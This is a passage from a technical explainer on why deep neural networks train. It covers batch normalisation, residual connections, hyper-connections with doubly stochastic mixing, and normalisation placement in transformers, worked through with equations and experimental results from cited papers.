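Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to reduced internal covariate shift. Whenever training updates the lower layers, the distribution of the inputs to the layers above changes, and those layers have to adapt. Fixing the mean and variance of those inputs should make the upper layers' task more stable. In a small network trained on MNIST, the inputs to a typical neuron drifted much less with batch normalisation. The smaller drift accompanied the gain, but this result doesn't show that it caused the gain.

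In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps training by stabilising the inputs to layers. They added noise after each batch normalisation layer in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, changing the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the layer inputs less stable than in a plain network without batch normalisation, but the noisy network still trained better than the plain one and almost as well as the normalised network without noise. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

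They also measured the shift as the change in a layer's gradient when the layers below it take their training step. By this measure, batch normalisation often increased the shift. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients before and after the step were nearly unrelated with batch normalisation and almost identical without it, yet the normalised network learned better. Together, these results are strong evidence against reduced covariate shift as the main reason batch normalisation helps.

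Santurkar and colleagues propose instead that batch normalisation makes the loss a smoother function of the weights. In normalised networks, the loss varied less along the direction of a training step. The gradient also changed less along that direction, by almost two orders of magnitude early in training. Training can take longer steps when the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. Other normalisations, which divided by the average absolute value or the largest value, had similar effects on smoothness and training.

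Their theorem concerns a single added layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's activations over the m inputs of the mini-batch, in the network without the added layer. With the layer, the squared length of the gradient is at most

(γ²/σ²) (‖g‖² − (1·g)²/m − (ŷ·g)²/m),

where ŷ is the vector of normalised activations and the dots stand for inner products. The bracket can only make the gradient smaller. It reflects the two directions that layer normalisation erases, with the inputs of the mini-batch in place of the neurons. The factor γ²/σ² can work either way. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) therefore describes the reduction as something that happens in certain situations, for example if γ is smaller than σ.

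Because of that condition, the theorem doesn't contradict the explosion. In the deep ReLU networks above, He's initial weights give σ² = 0.68, so with γ = 1 the factor is 1.47, which equals the growth per layer. The smoothing that Santurkar and colleagues measured therefore doesn't extend to the start of training in very deep networks.

The third explanation is that batch normalisation lets networks train at larger learning rates. Without it, a fivefold increase in the learning rate made Inception's weights overflow, while the normalised network still trained at 30 times the original rate. Ioffe and Szegedy's rule for rescaled weights gives a mechanism, because a step that is too long enlarges the weights, which shrinks the next gradient. According to Yang and colleagues, Bjorck and others also credit larger learning rates in residual networks, where they found that batch normalisation improves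 the gradients.

This account is compatible with a smoother loss, which would itself permit larger steps. But larger steps can't be the whole benefit, because batch normalisation more than halved Inception's training time at an unchanged learning rate. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that normalisation may also help by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, since training the two separately can be faster.

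None of these explanations concerns how smoothly the network's output depends on its input. Enlarging the weights in front of a batch normalisation layer makes the loss less steep in those weights but leaves the input-output Jacobian unchanged, as with rescaled ReLU layers. A loss that is smoother in the weights is therefore not evidence that the network resists adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to mislead it.

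## Residual connections

A residual connection copies a block's input past the block and adds the block's own result to the copy:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁).

A residual block adds a copy of its input, called the skip, to the output of a function Fₗ, called the branch. The running sum that passes from block to block is the residual stream. The block's Jacobian is I + Bₗ, where Bₗ is the Jacobian of the branch. The identity matrix I has a gain of exactly one in every direction, and training can't change it, whereas orthogonal weights guarantee such a gain only at the start of training and only for nearly linear layers. But the gain of the whole block also depends on Bₗ, so small departures from one can still compound across blocks.

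### A sum over paths

Multiplying out the Jacobians of three blocks gives eight terms:

(I + B₃)(I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₂B₁ + B₃B₁ + B₃B₂ + B₃B₂B₁.

Each term corresponds to one path through the network, which takes either the skip or the branch at every block. A network of L blocks has 2ᴸ such paths, while a plain network has only the one that runs through every layer. If each branch has a gain of 0.1, the path through every branch has a gain of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after 100 blocks, but the first term, which takes every skip, is still I. The expansion is exact for the Jacobian at any input. The output doesn't split up this way, because a nonlinear branch can't process the parts of its input separately.

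Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured which paths carry the gradient in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks that classified CIFAR-10 images. A path's length is the number of branches it runs through, and more than 95% of the paths in this network have lengths of 19 to 35. To isolate paths of a given length, they picked that many blocks at random and sent the gradient backward through only the branches in those blocks and only the skips in the others. The gradient shrank exponentially with path length. After weighting by the number of paths of each length, they found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths of length 5 to 17, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

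Gradients therefore still vanish along long paths, and the network trains because it also has short ones. The expansion also helps explain why, in their experiments, removing a single block from the trained network usually made little difference, while removing a layer from a plain network ruined its performance. A path through 11 of the 54 branches has about a one-in-five chance of using any particular block.

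Skip connections also reduce shattering, in which gradients change erratically from one input to the next, because the path that uses only skips is the same for every input. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that gradient correlations fall much more slowly with depth in residual networks than in plain ones.

### From gates to the identity

The LSTM already carried its memory cell from one time step to the next by addition. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, adapted its gates to depth:

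y = t F(x) + (1 − t) x,

where the network computes a gate t between 0 and 1 for each neuron. They started the gates near zero, so each layer at first mostly copied its input. Highway networks trained well at 100 layers, a depth at which plain networks did poorly.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) removed the gates in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They began with a failure of plain networks on ImageNet, shown here as error rates on the validation images:

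| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| With skips | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also had the higher training error, so overfitting was not the reason. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and making the extra layers identity maps, but gradient descent didn't find such a solution. Vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, because the networks used batch normalisation and their gradients were of reasonable size.

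On CIFAR-10, the error of residual networks fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110. A network of 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, but its error was 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

In a second paper, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the same team replaced the identity skip connections in the 110-layer network with other kinds.

| Skip | Branch | Test error |
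|---|---|---|
| Identity | unchanged | 6.61% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | multiplied by 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | unchanged | above 20% |
| Gate that starts at 0.5 | unchanged | 12.86% |
| Gate that starts at 0.998 | unchanged | 6.91% |
| Learned weights at each image position | unchanged | 12.22% |

With skips of 0.5, the path that avoids all branches has a gain of 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. With gates of 0.998, its gain is about 0.9. The gated and learned skips can represent the identity, so these networks could in principle have done as well as the original. Their worse results suggest that they were harder to train, not that they lacked expressive power.

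### Branches that agree and branches that don't

Let a small change v of length one enter a block. The squared length of the change that leaves it is

‖v + Bv‖² = 1 + 2 v·Bv + ‖Bv‖².

Suppose every residual branch has a gain of 0.1, so that a small change in its input changes its output by one-tenth as much. The skip connection adds the input change to the branch's change. If the two have the same direction, the block's gain is 1.1, and the gain over 100 blocks is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If their directions are unrelated, the squared gain averages 1.01 per block, and the gain over 100 blocks is the square root of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 1.64. If they have opposite directions, the block's gain is 0.9, and the gain over 100 blocks is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Skip connections thus change the rate at which derivatives grow or shrink, but a residual network can still have exploding or vanishing gradients.

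With independent random weights, the branches are unrelated on average. Training adjusts all of them to reduce the same loss, so they may become related.

In the unrelated case, the squared gain of L blocks is (1 + b²)ᴸ, where b is the gain of a branch. If b = 1, 100 blocks multiply the length of a change by about 10¹⁵. Scaling each of these branches by 1/√L reduces the squared gain to (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds e ≈ 2.718. If the branches are aligned, the gain can still grow large with depth despite this scaling.

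| Gain of each branch | 100 blocks, unrelated | 100 blocks, aligned | 1,000 blocks, unrelated | 1,000 blocks, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 13,800 | 145 | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| 1/√L | 1.64 | 13,800 | 1.65 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 1/L | 1.005 | 2.70 | 1.0005 | 2.72 |

A bound that holds for any alignment requires scaling each branch by 1/L. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) proves such a bound for branches whose spectral norm is at most K before scaling. The largest gain of the whole network is at most (1 + K/L)ᴸ, which is below eᴷ. For L greater than K, the smallest gain is at least (1 − K/L)ᴸ, which approaches e⁻ᴷ as L grows. The limits eᴷ and e⁻ᴷ don't depend on depth, but they are far apart when K is large. For K = 10, they are about 22,000 and 0.00005. They also don't bound the gradients with respect to the weights.

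The smaller factor, 1/L, also leaves the network doing little more than copying its input at the start of training. With unrelated branches, 1,000 blocks scaled this way together add a change only about 3% as long as the input. Peyré points out that practical residual networks don't always use this scaling, and that independently drawn layers need not approach the smooth limit it is designed for.

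### Starting the branches at zero

*ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each residual branch by a learned number α that starts at zero, so the branches initially add nothing. The Jacobian of the stack is then exactly the identity, whatever activation function the branches use, and the network starts with perfect dynamical isometry. The gradient for the weights inside a branch contains the factor α, so the first training step changes α but not these weights, which begin to learn on the second step. Bachlechner and colleagues used the method to train transformers with 120 layers.

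Fixup, from *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019), sets the last weight matrix of each branch to zero. It also scales down the other matrices so that a training step changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on depth. For branches with two weight matrices, the scaling factor is 1/√L. The network needs a few learned scalars but no normalisation layers, and it trained stably even with 10,000 layers.

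These methods determine only where training starts. The α's and the zeroed matrices are ordinary weights, and a trained branch can have any gain.

### Why normalised residual networks grow slowly

Normalisation layers can shrink the branches without any special starting weights. Suppose the residual stream starts with a mean square of 1, and every branch normalises its input and adds an unrelated output with a mean square of 1. The mean square of the stream is then l when it reaches block l. The normalisation divides by √l, so if the rest of the branch has a gain of one, the squared gain of the branch is 1/l. Over 100 blocks the squared gain is

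(1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2) … (1 + 1/100) = 2/1 × 3/2 × … × 101/100 = 101.

Every numerator cancels the next denominator, so the gain is about 10 and grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially. In this simple case the stream grows by the same factor, so a 1% change stays at 1%.

With ReLU and batch normalisation, relative changes grow. Each layer of a plain network multiplies the squared gain by 1.467. In a residual network with one normalised ReLU layer per branch, the same number becomes an exponent, so the squared gain grows roughly as L¹·⁴⁷, while the squared differences between inputs grow as L. After 100 blocks, the squared length of a small change has grown about 7-fold relative to those squared differences. After 100 plain layers, the factor would be about 4 × 10¹⁶.

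*Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2018) derives how the size of a small disturbance, relative to the signal, changes through the layers of fully connected and convolutional networks at the start of training. In plain networks, with or without batch normalisation, repeated multiplication across layers eventually leads to a pathology, such as a disturbance that outgrows the signal exponentially. In residual networks with batch normalisation, the disturbance's relative size follows a power law in depth.

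De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, concluded that batch normalisation makes very deep residual networks trainable by shrinking the branches relative to the skip. At the start of training, it shrinks a typical branch by a factor on the order of the square root of depth. To test this, they removed the normalisation and multiplied each branch by a learned number, initially zero or 1/√L. Deep networks still trained, so they don't need batch normalisation if something else keeps the branches small.

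They also examined whether batch normalisation helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates, as others had proposed. Normalised networks tolerated larger learning rates, but these helped little when mini-batches were small.

### Hyper-connections

Recent language models have tested what happens when the skip is no longer the identity. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single residual stream with n parallel streams, usually four. Each block reads a weighted sum of the streams, writes its result back to all of them with another set of weights, and mixes the streams with a learned n-by-n matrix:

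Xₗ₊₁ = Hₗ Xₗ + wₗ Fₗ(rₗ Xₗ).

Here X has one row per stream, r holds the read weights, w holds the write weights, and H is the mixing matrix. The network computes r, w and H partly from the streams. Since n is much smaller than the width of a stream, the mixing requires little arithmetic.

For a change in the streams, the path that avoids every branch now has the Jacobian H_L … H₂H₁ in place of I, if we hold the mixing matrices fixed. Its gain can compound like that of any other product. Take two streams with

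```
H = | 1    0.1 |
    | 0.1  1   |
```

Each layer multiplies equal changes to the two streams by 1.1 and opposite changes by 0.9. After 100 layers, the gains are again about 13,800 and 0.00003.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports this growth in a language model with 27 billion parameters. It measures the product of the mixing matrices by its largest row sum for the forward direction and its largest column sum for the backward direction. Both would be 1 without mixing, but the peak was near 3,000. A row sum of 3,000 in a four-by-four matrix implies a spectral norm of at least 1,500. An average gain of about 1.14 per layer produces a total gain of about 3,000 over 60 layers.

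The training loss surged around step 12,000, and the gradient became unstable at the same time. The model still scored higher than an ordinary residual network on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues reported.

### Doubly stochastic mixing

*mHC* (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) addresses this by allowing only doubly stochastic mixing matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Each stream therefore receives a weighted average of the old streams, and each old stream passes on a total weight of 1.

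Products of doubly stochastic matrices can't explode. Row sums of 1 mean that H maps the vector of ones to itself. If two matrices both do this, so does their product, and the same argument applies to the columns. The product also has no negative entries, so it is doubly stochastic too. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams and so preserve length. Such an average can't lengthen any vector, and it leaves the vector of ones unchanged, so the spectral norm of the product is exactly 1 at any depth.

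To obtain such a matrix, the network computes n² unrestricted numbers and exponentiates them, which makes them positive. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm then alternately divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. One pass on a small example looks like this:

```
start              columns divided       rows divided
| 3  1 |           | 0.75  0.50 |        | 0.60  0.40 |
| 1  1 |           | 0.25  0.50 |        | 0.33  0.67 |
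```

The rows now sum to 1, but the columns sum to 0.93 and 1.07. After a second pass, the columns are within 0.5% of 1. Xie and colleagues use 20 passes and normalize the rows last. The row sums, which determine the forward gain, are therefore exact, but the column sums, which determine the backward gain, are approximate. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these errors compounded to a gain of at most about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 without the constraint.

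The surge in the loss disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual network. Training took 6.7% longer. The surge and the large gain disappeared together, which makes it more plausible that the gain caused the surge. However, the new design also changed how the network computes its read and write weights, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gain.

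Other experiments show that unconstrained mixing isn't always this harmful. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model with constrained and unconstrained mixing, and the unconstrained version reached a slightly lower loss. But in the much smaller models of *cmHC* (2026), unconstrained mixing gave the least stable gradients and, at 48 layers, the highest loss of all the four-stream designs.

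### What the constraint takes away

A mixing matrix with a spectral norm of 1 prevents growth but allows decay. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, separate the streams into their mean and their differences from it. Doubly stochastic mixing leaves the mean unchanged, so the mean follows the update of an ordinary residual network, with each branch multiplied by the average write weight. The results for aligned and unrelated branches therefore still apply to the mean. The constraint limits the gain of the path that bypasses the branches, but the branches themselves can still amplify.

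The differences between streams shrink at every layer by at least the factor

σ₂ ≤ 1 − n × (smallest entry of H),

where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value. If the smallest entry of a four-by-four matrix is 0.02, σ₂ is at most 0.92, and at most 8% of the differences remain after 30 layers. This accounts for an observation by Xie and colleagues. Many entries of their single-layer matrices lay between 0.05 and 0.5, but the products over 30 or more layers were nearly uniform, with all entries between about 0.17 and 0.35. What an early block writes into the differences between streams thus fades, and only its contribution to the mean lasts. Among doubly stochastic matrices, only the permutations preserve all differences, and they don't mix anything.

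The same singular value determines how fast the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm converges. Near the limit, each pass multiplies the error by σ₂². In the example above, σ₂ is 0.268 at the limit, so each pass should multiply the error by 0.072, and the column error did fall from 0.067 to 0.0048 in one pass. With a σ₂ of 0.99, 20 passes leave about two thirds of the error. The algorithm therefore projects poorly when the matrix preserves the differences for many layers.

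### Alternative constraints

Some later designs make the mixing matrix exactly doubly stochastic. mHC-lite computes it as a weighted average of all permutation matrices, which works for four streams (24 permutations) but not for ten (3.6 million). KromHC builds the matrix from smaller ones, and *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) fills it in entry by entry, within the limits set by the row and column sums. Exactness made little difference in Lyubinin's small language models, where three exact designs had losses of 3.486 to 3.487, averaged over five runs, and the approximate Sinkhorn-Knopp version had a loss of 3.483.

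Other methods preserve the differences between streams. *oHC* (2026) uses rotations, which have a gain of one in every direction. But a rotation generally changes the mean of the streams, so the mean no longer behaves like an ordinary residual network, as it does under doubly stochastic mixing. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) keeps the row sums, column sums and spectral norm of the mixing matrix at 1, but allows negative entries. This preserves the mean and lets the network preserve some differences between streams while shrinking others.

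*cmHC* instead forces the streams to mix by blending each mixing matrix with the uniform one. A small amount of blending in the first two layers worked best. Blending in every layer made the streams too similar, and in 48-layer models it increased the loss. The gain over plain doubly stochastic mixing was small, at 0.002 in a model with 6 billion parameters. It was larger in a model with 300 billion parameters, at 0.016, but this was measured only at step 2,000, too early to predict the final result.

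*cmHC* tests four streams that don't mix. In its 48-layer models on one dataset, validation loss was 3.244 with one stream, 3.191 with four unmixed streams, and 3.192 with doubly stochastic mixing. Almost all of the benefit came from having several streams with learned read and write weights, rather than from mixing them.

### Matrices that stay near the identity

Trained networks often make little use of their ability to mix streams. Later papers mostly credit this finding to Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (June 2026). In their small language models, the first mixing matrices combined the streams considerably, but most deeper ones were close to the identity. They then trained models with five out of six mixing matrices fixed to the identity. On the text collection used for training, perplexity (lower means better prediction) went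 from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On one other collection, the large model's perplexity rose clearly, from 50.95 to 55.15.

Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in a model with 750 million parameters. Their paper first appeared in March 2026, but they have since revised it, so it is unclear which group reported the pattern first.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* The model has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. We can calculate from their averages that a stream takes about 9% of its new value from the other streams at each mixing step in layers 0 to 21, and about 2% in layers 22 to 42. They then changed the mixing matrices without retraining the model.

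| Change to the mixing matrices | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 11.16 |
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 11.37 |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 15.78 |
| Each matrix in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 11.18 |

The early matrices clearly matter to this model, but they hardly need to adapt to the text. The rest of the network had learned to rely on those matrices, so the third row doesn't show that a model needs mixing to perform well.

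A better way to answer that question is to train a model without mixing from the start. Zhang and colleagues compared the components of hyper-connections in their 15-billion-parameter model.

| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual network | none | 1.678 |
| Learned | unconstrained | 1.657 |
| Learned | doubly stochastic | 1.659 |
| Learned | identity | 1.660 |
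| Fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Fixed | doubly stochastic | 1.678 |

The last row had to match the first because, with fixed weights, every block reads the mean of the streams and writes equally to all of them. Doubly stochastic mixing can't change that mean, so the model is an ordinary residual network. Unconstrained mixing can change the mean, so it helps even with fixed weights. This also explains why Xie and colleagues found that mixing brought most of the benefit of hyper-connections, since they tested unconstrained mixing. With learned weights, replacing doubly stochastic mixing with the identity raised the loss by only 0.001, and at 30 billion parameters the two had the same loss.

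The reason the matrices stay near the identity is less clear. They start there, and *cmHC* shows that the starting point matters, because matrices that started close to another permutation stayed close to it for the experiment's 10,000 training steps. Li and colleagues explain this by the Sinkhorn-Knopp step, which passes on so little of the gradient near a permutation that gradient descent moves the matrices away only slowly. Liu and colleagues think instead that training keeps the matrices from mixing the streams because mixing would shrink the differences between them. The experiment with other permutations can't distinguish between these explanations, because every permutation preserves the differences.

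Several designs have now returned to the identity mapping. *Chimera* (2026), an image-generating model, keeps multiple streams with learned read and write weights but doesn't mix them. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's language model Hy4-preview does the same. Zhang and colleagues propose a version that also computes the weights for four half-blocks at once. At the largest width they tested, their version lengthened training by 2.4%, compared with about 7% for doubly stochastic mixing.

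They also trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the usual learning rate. With doubly stochastic mixing, the size of the gradient spiked to about 1.9 million, while both versions without mixing stayed stable. The product of exact doubly stochastic matrices has a spectral norm of 1 at any learning rate, so a norm of 1 isn't enough by itself to keep training stable.

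## Where transformers place normalisation

A transformer is a residual network whose blocks each contain two branches that add their results to the residual stream. The attention branch combines information from different tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the text, with larger weights for tokens that match better. The feedforward branch then processes each token separately. It widens the token's vector with one weight matrix, usually about fourfold, applies an activation function, and narrows the vector again with a second matrix. The placement of the normalisation layers determines whether the skip path keeps its gain of one.

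### Two equations and their Jacobians

The original transformer of 2017 used Post-Norm, which normalises the stream after every addition:

xₗ = Norm(xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁)).

Most current language models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only what the branch reads:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(Norm(xₗ₋₁)),

with one more normalisation after the last block. If Nₗ is the Jacobian of the normalisation layer and Bₗ that of the branch, the chain rule gives

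Post-Norm: Nₗ(I + Bₗ)

Pre-Norm: I + BₗNₗ.

In Pre-Norm, the path that follows every skip connection has a gain of exactly one up to the final normalisation. In Post-Norm, each layer's normalisation Jacobian also multiplies the skip connection, so the same path has the Jacobian N_L … N₂N₁.

Suppose the normalised stream has a mean square of 1 and each branch adds an unrelated output with a mean square of 0.5, as a ReLU feedforward branch typically does at the start of training. The sum has a mean square of 1.5, so each normalisation divides the squared length of a small change by 1.5. After 48 additions, the skip path multiplies the length of the change by about 0.00006. The Jacobian as a whole need not shrink, because each branch also raises the mean squared gain from 1 to 1.5 before normalisation. But nearly all of the gradient that survives has passed through branches.

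### Gradients at the start of training

Post-Norm transformers usually need a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises over the first few thousand steps. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied the gradients of untrained networks to find out why. They first measured the warm-up's effect on German-to-English translation using BLEU, a score for agreement with human translations. A Post-Norm model scored about 34 with a warm-up of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. With a warm-up of 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

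Their theorem bounds the gradient for the last feedforward matrix. With Post-Norm the bound doesn't depend on the number of layers L, while with Pre-Norm it falls as 1/√L. The difference comes from the final normalisation in a Pre-Norm network, which divides the gradient by the square root of the stream's mean square. By that point the mean square has grown to between 1 + L/2 and 1 + 3L/2. The proof assumes uniform attention weights and gives only upper bounds, but measurements in ordinary untrained models agreed with it. As the models became deeper, this gradient stayed at about 1.6 with Post-Norm and fell with Pre-Norm.

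Within one model, Post-Norm gradients were largest near the output and shrank towards the input, while Pre-Norm gradients were nearly the same size in every layer. A large learning rate at the start of training is therefore risky for the top layers of a Post-Norm network. Pre-Norm models reached a BLEU score of about 34 without any warm-up, and needed 9 passes through the data to perform as well as Post-Norm models did after 15.

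*Mix-LN* (2024) confirmed that gradients vanish in the early layers of Post-Norm language models, but found that Pre-Norm gradients diminish in the later layers. The Pre-Norm finding is compatible with what Xiong and colleagues found in six-layer models, because the backward signal in a normalised residual network grows roughly with the square root of depth on its way to the input, which is a modest factor over six layers.

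### How Post-Norm training collapses

Large gradients near the output explain why training is fragile in its first steps, but some Post-Norm runs fail much later. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces these later failures to token vectors that become nearly identical. The paper measures token similarity as the share of the vectors' total squared length that comes from their common mean, so a similarity of 1 means that all tokens have the same vector.

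Tokens already become more alike in untrained networks. Language models use causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. With random starting weights, the attention weights are nearly uniform, so the attention branch adds to each token a transformed average of all the tokens so far. These averages resemble one another more than the tokens do, so adding them makes the tokens more alike. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the uniform average from the attention weights, most of this increase in similarity disappeared. The feedforward branch slightly counteracts the increase.

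In a Post-Norm network this push is equally strong in every block, because normalisation keeps resetting the stream to the same size. In a Pre-Norm network the stream grows, so the relative weight of attention falls roughly as 1/l at layer l.

To see what training does with this starting point, Wang and colleagues trained 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. At a peak learning rate of 0.0006, a Post-Norm model trained normally for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, it collapsed at around step 2,644. Once the tokens are nearly identical, weight updates enlarge the sums that enter the normalisation layers. The backward gradient then changes at each branch by a factor of at most

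a / r,

where r is the size of the sum and a is the factor by which the skip and branch together enlarge the gradient. During the collapse a rose, but stayed below 2.5, and r rose faster. The factor fell below one in most of the layers they measured. Within about ten steps, the gradients in the early layers shrank by orders of magnitude, so those layers could no longer learn to make the tokens distinct again.

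If all tokens have the same vector, the model makes the same prediction at every position, and the best it can do is give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the data. The loss of the collapsed runs stayed close to the loss from that prediction. Pre-Norm avoids getting stuck in this state because r divides only the gradient through the branch. The account explains well why a collapsed network stays collapsed, but less fully why the collapse begins, since Wang and colleagues don't know what triggers the sudden rise in similarity at a particular step.

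### Rank and the ratio of branch to skip

The usual argument for skip connections is that they preserve the size of gradients. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) argues that they also preserve the gradient's effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of it. A long product of layer Jacobians loses effective rank. A skip connection adds the identity, which treats all directions alike, and this restores some of the rank the branch has lost. In a network with a skip only at every fourth block, the effective rank fell through the blocks in between and jumped at each skip.

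Everett's standard network has 48 feedforward blocks of width 256, with ReLU activations and no attention. Everett measures the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian at random weights and a random input, using Roy and Vetterli's formula, and gives it as a share of the width.

The rank depends on how strong each branch is relative to its skip. Everett measures this with the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the branch's root-mean-square gain: the root of the summed squared entries of the branch Jacobian, divided by the same quantity for the identity. If the ratio is large, most of the gradient passes through branches, where it loses rank. If it is small, the rank is preserved, but the Jacobian consists mostly of paths through few branches. The gradient for one block then barely reflects what the other blocks do with its output, and the network behaves like a sum of shallow networks. With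 full-strength branches, the paths that pass through exactly three of the 48 branches contributed most to the Jacobian. When Everett scaled the branches by 1/√48, the path that skips every branch contributed most.

Where the normalisation layer sits determines how the ratio changes with depth. Post-Norm resets the stream at every block, so the squared ratio stays at 1/2 for a ReLU branch with standard weights. In Pre-Norm the stream grows while the branch still reads an input of size one, and Everett's formulas give a squared ratio of 1/(l + 1) at block l. In a random network the branch Jacobians are unrelated, so their squares add, and we can calculate how large the sum of all branches becomes relative to the identity:

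| Blocks | Post-Norm | Pre-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 48 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 384 | 13.9 | 2.4 |

Everett measured 14 and 2.4 at 384 blocks. With Post-Norm, the branches come to outweigh the identity, and the effective rank falls towards zero. With Pre-Norm, the branches stay comparable to the identity, and the effective rank levels off at a moderate value.

The rank collapses in Post-Norm because its layers keep the branches at full strength, and the branches destroy the rank. The Jacobian of RMSNorm also erases one direction, and in Post-Norm the whole gradient has to pass through it. To test whether this causes the collapse, Everett treated the size r as a constant when differentiating, which leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the normalisation Jacobian a multiple of the identity. The rank collapsed just as before, and the two versions never differed by more than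 0.4% of the full rank. A network without any normalisation lost rank at the same speed as Post-Norm, since the gain of a ReLU branch doesn't depend on the size of its input.

The rank depended only on the ratio multiplied by √L, where L is the number of blocks. Scaling branches by 1/√L therefore makes the starting rank the same at every depth, which is another reason to use that scaling.

### Does the rank predict training?

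Everett then trained such networks on CIFAR-10 at several depths and weight scales, with learning rates up to 0.01. The table gives the highest learning rate at which a network reached 40% accuracy (guessing gives 10%).

| Blocks | Pre-Norm | Post-Norm, half-size weights | Post-Norm, standard weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
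| 192 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | none |
| 384 | 0.01 | 0.00003 | none |

Halving the weights in both matrices of a branch divides its ratio by four, which postpones the failure. Accuracy fell towards chance in networks whose effective rank at the start had dropped to 1–2% of the width. In the Pre-Norm networks, the rank never fell below 20% of the width, and all of them trained.

The match is close, but it doesn't prove that low rank causes the failure, because depth and weight scale also affect other things, such as the relative sizes of gradients in different layers. In another of Everett's experiments, each branch has a single matrix followed by ReLU, which adds a positive mean to every neuron. These means accumulate along the same direction in every block, so the stream becomes nearly the same for all inputs, with an effective rank of about two at the start of training. Yet with Pre-Norm, these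 networks reached an accuracy within a percentage point of that of ordinary ones. This shows that a low rank at the start doesn't always prevent successful training, although the rank here is that of the activations, not of the Jacobian, and CIFAR-10 is an easy task.

The standard feedforward branch avoids this pile-up because its second matrix turns each block's mean in a different random direction. Widening the layer between the two matrices also helps the branch Jacobian reach full rank. ReLU switches off about half of the neurons, so full rank needs a middle layer at least twice as wide as the stream. At exactly twice the width, some directions still have a gain near zero, but the usual factor of four leaves a margin.

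All of this concerns untrained networks. Everett also checked whether training aligns the feedforward branches of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, two older language models. Before training, the branches were unrelated. After training, the sum of their Jacobians was 1.78 times as large in Small and 2.23 times as large in Medium as unrelated branches would give. Perfectly aligned branches would give 3.26 and 4.59. Trained branches lie between the two cases that bound the growth of a residual network. The stream also grew faster after training, mostly in the last blocks, which weakens the later branches further.

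### The curse of depth

Because the branches fade, a deep Pre-Norm network remains trainable, but its later blocks do little. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) named this problem in the title of their paper, *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They removed layers one at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing a later layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, often reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes increased it slightly, whereas removing an early layer reduced it severely. In LLaMA2-13B, the direction of the stream hardly changed over the last third of the network. In LLaMA2-7B, the average Jacobians of the later blocks were close to the identity.

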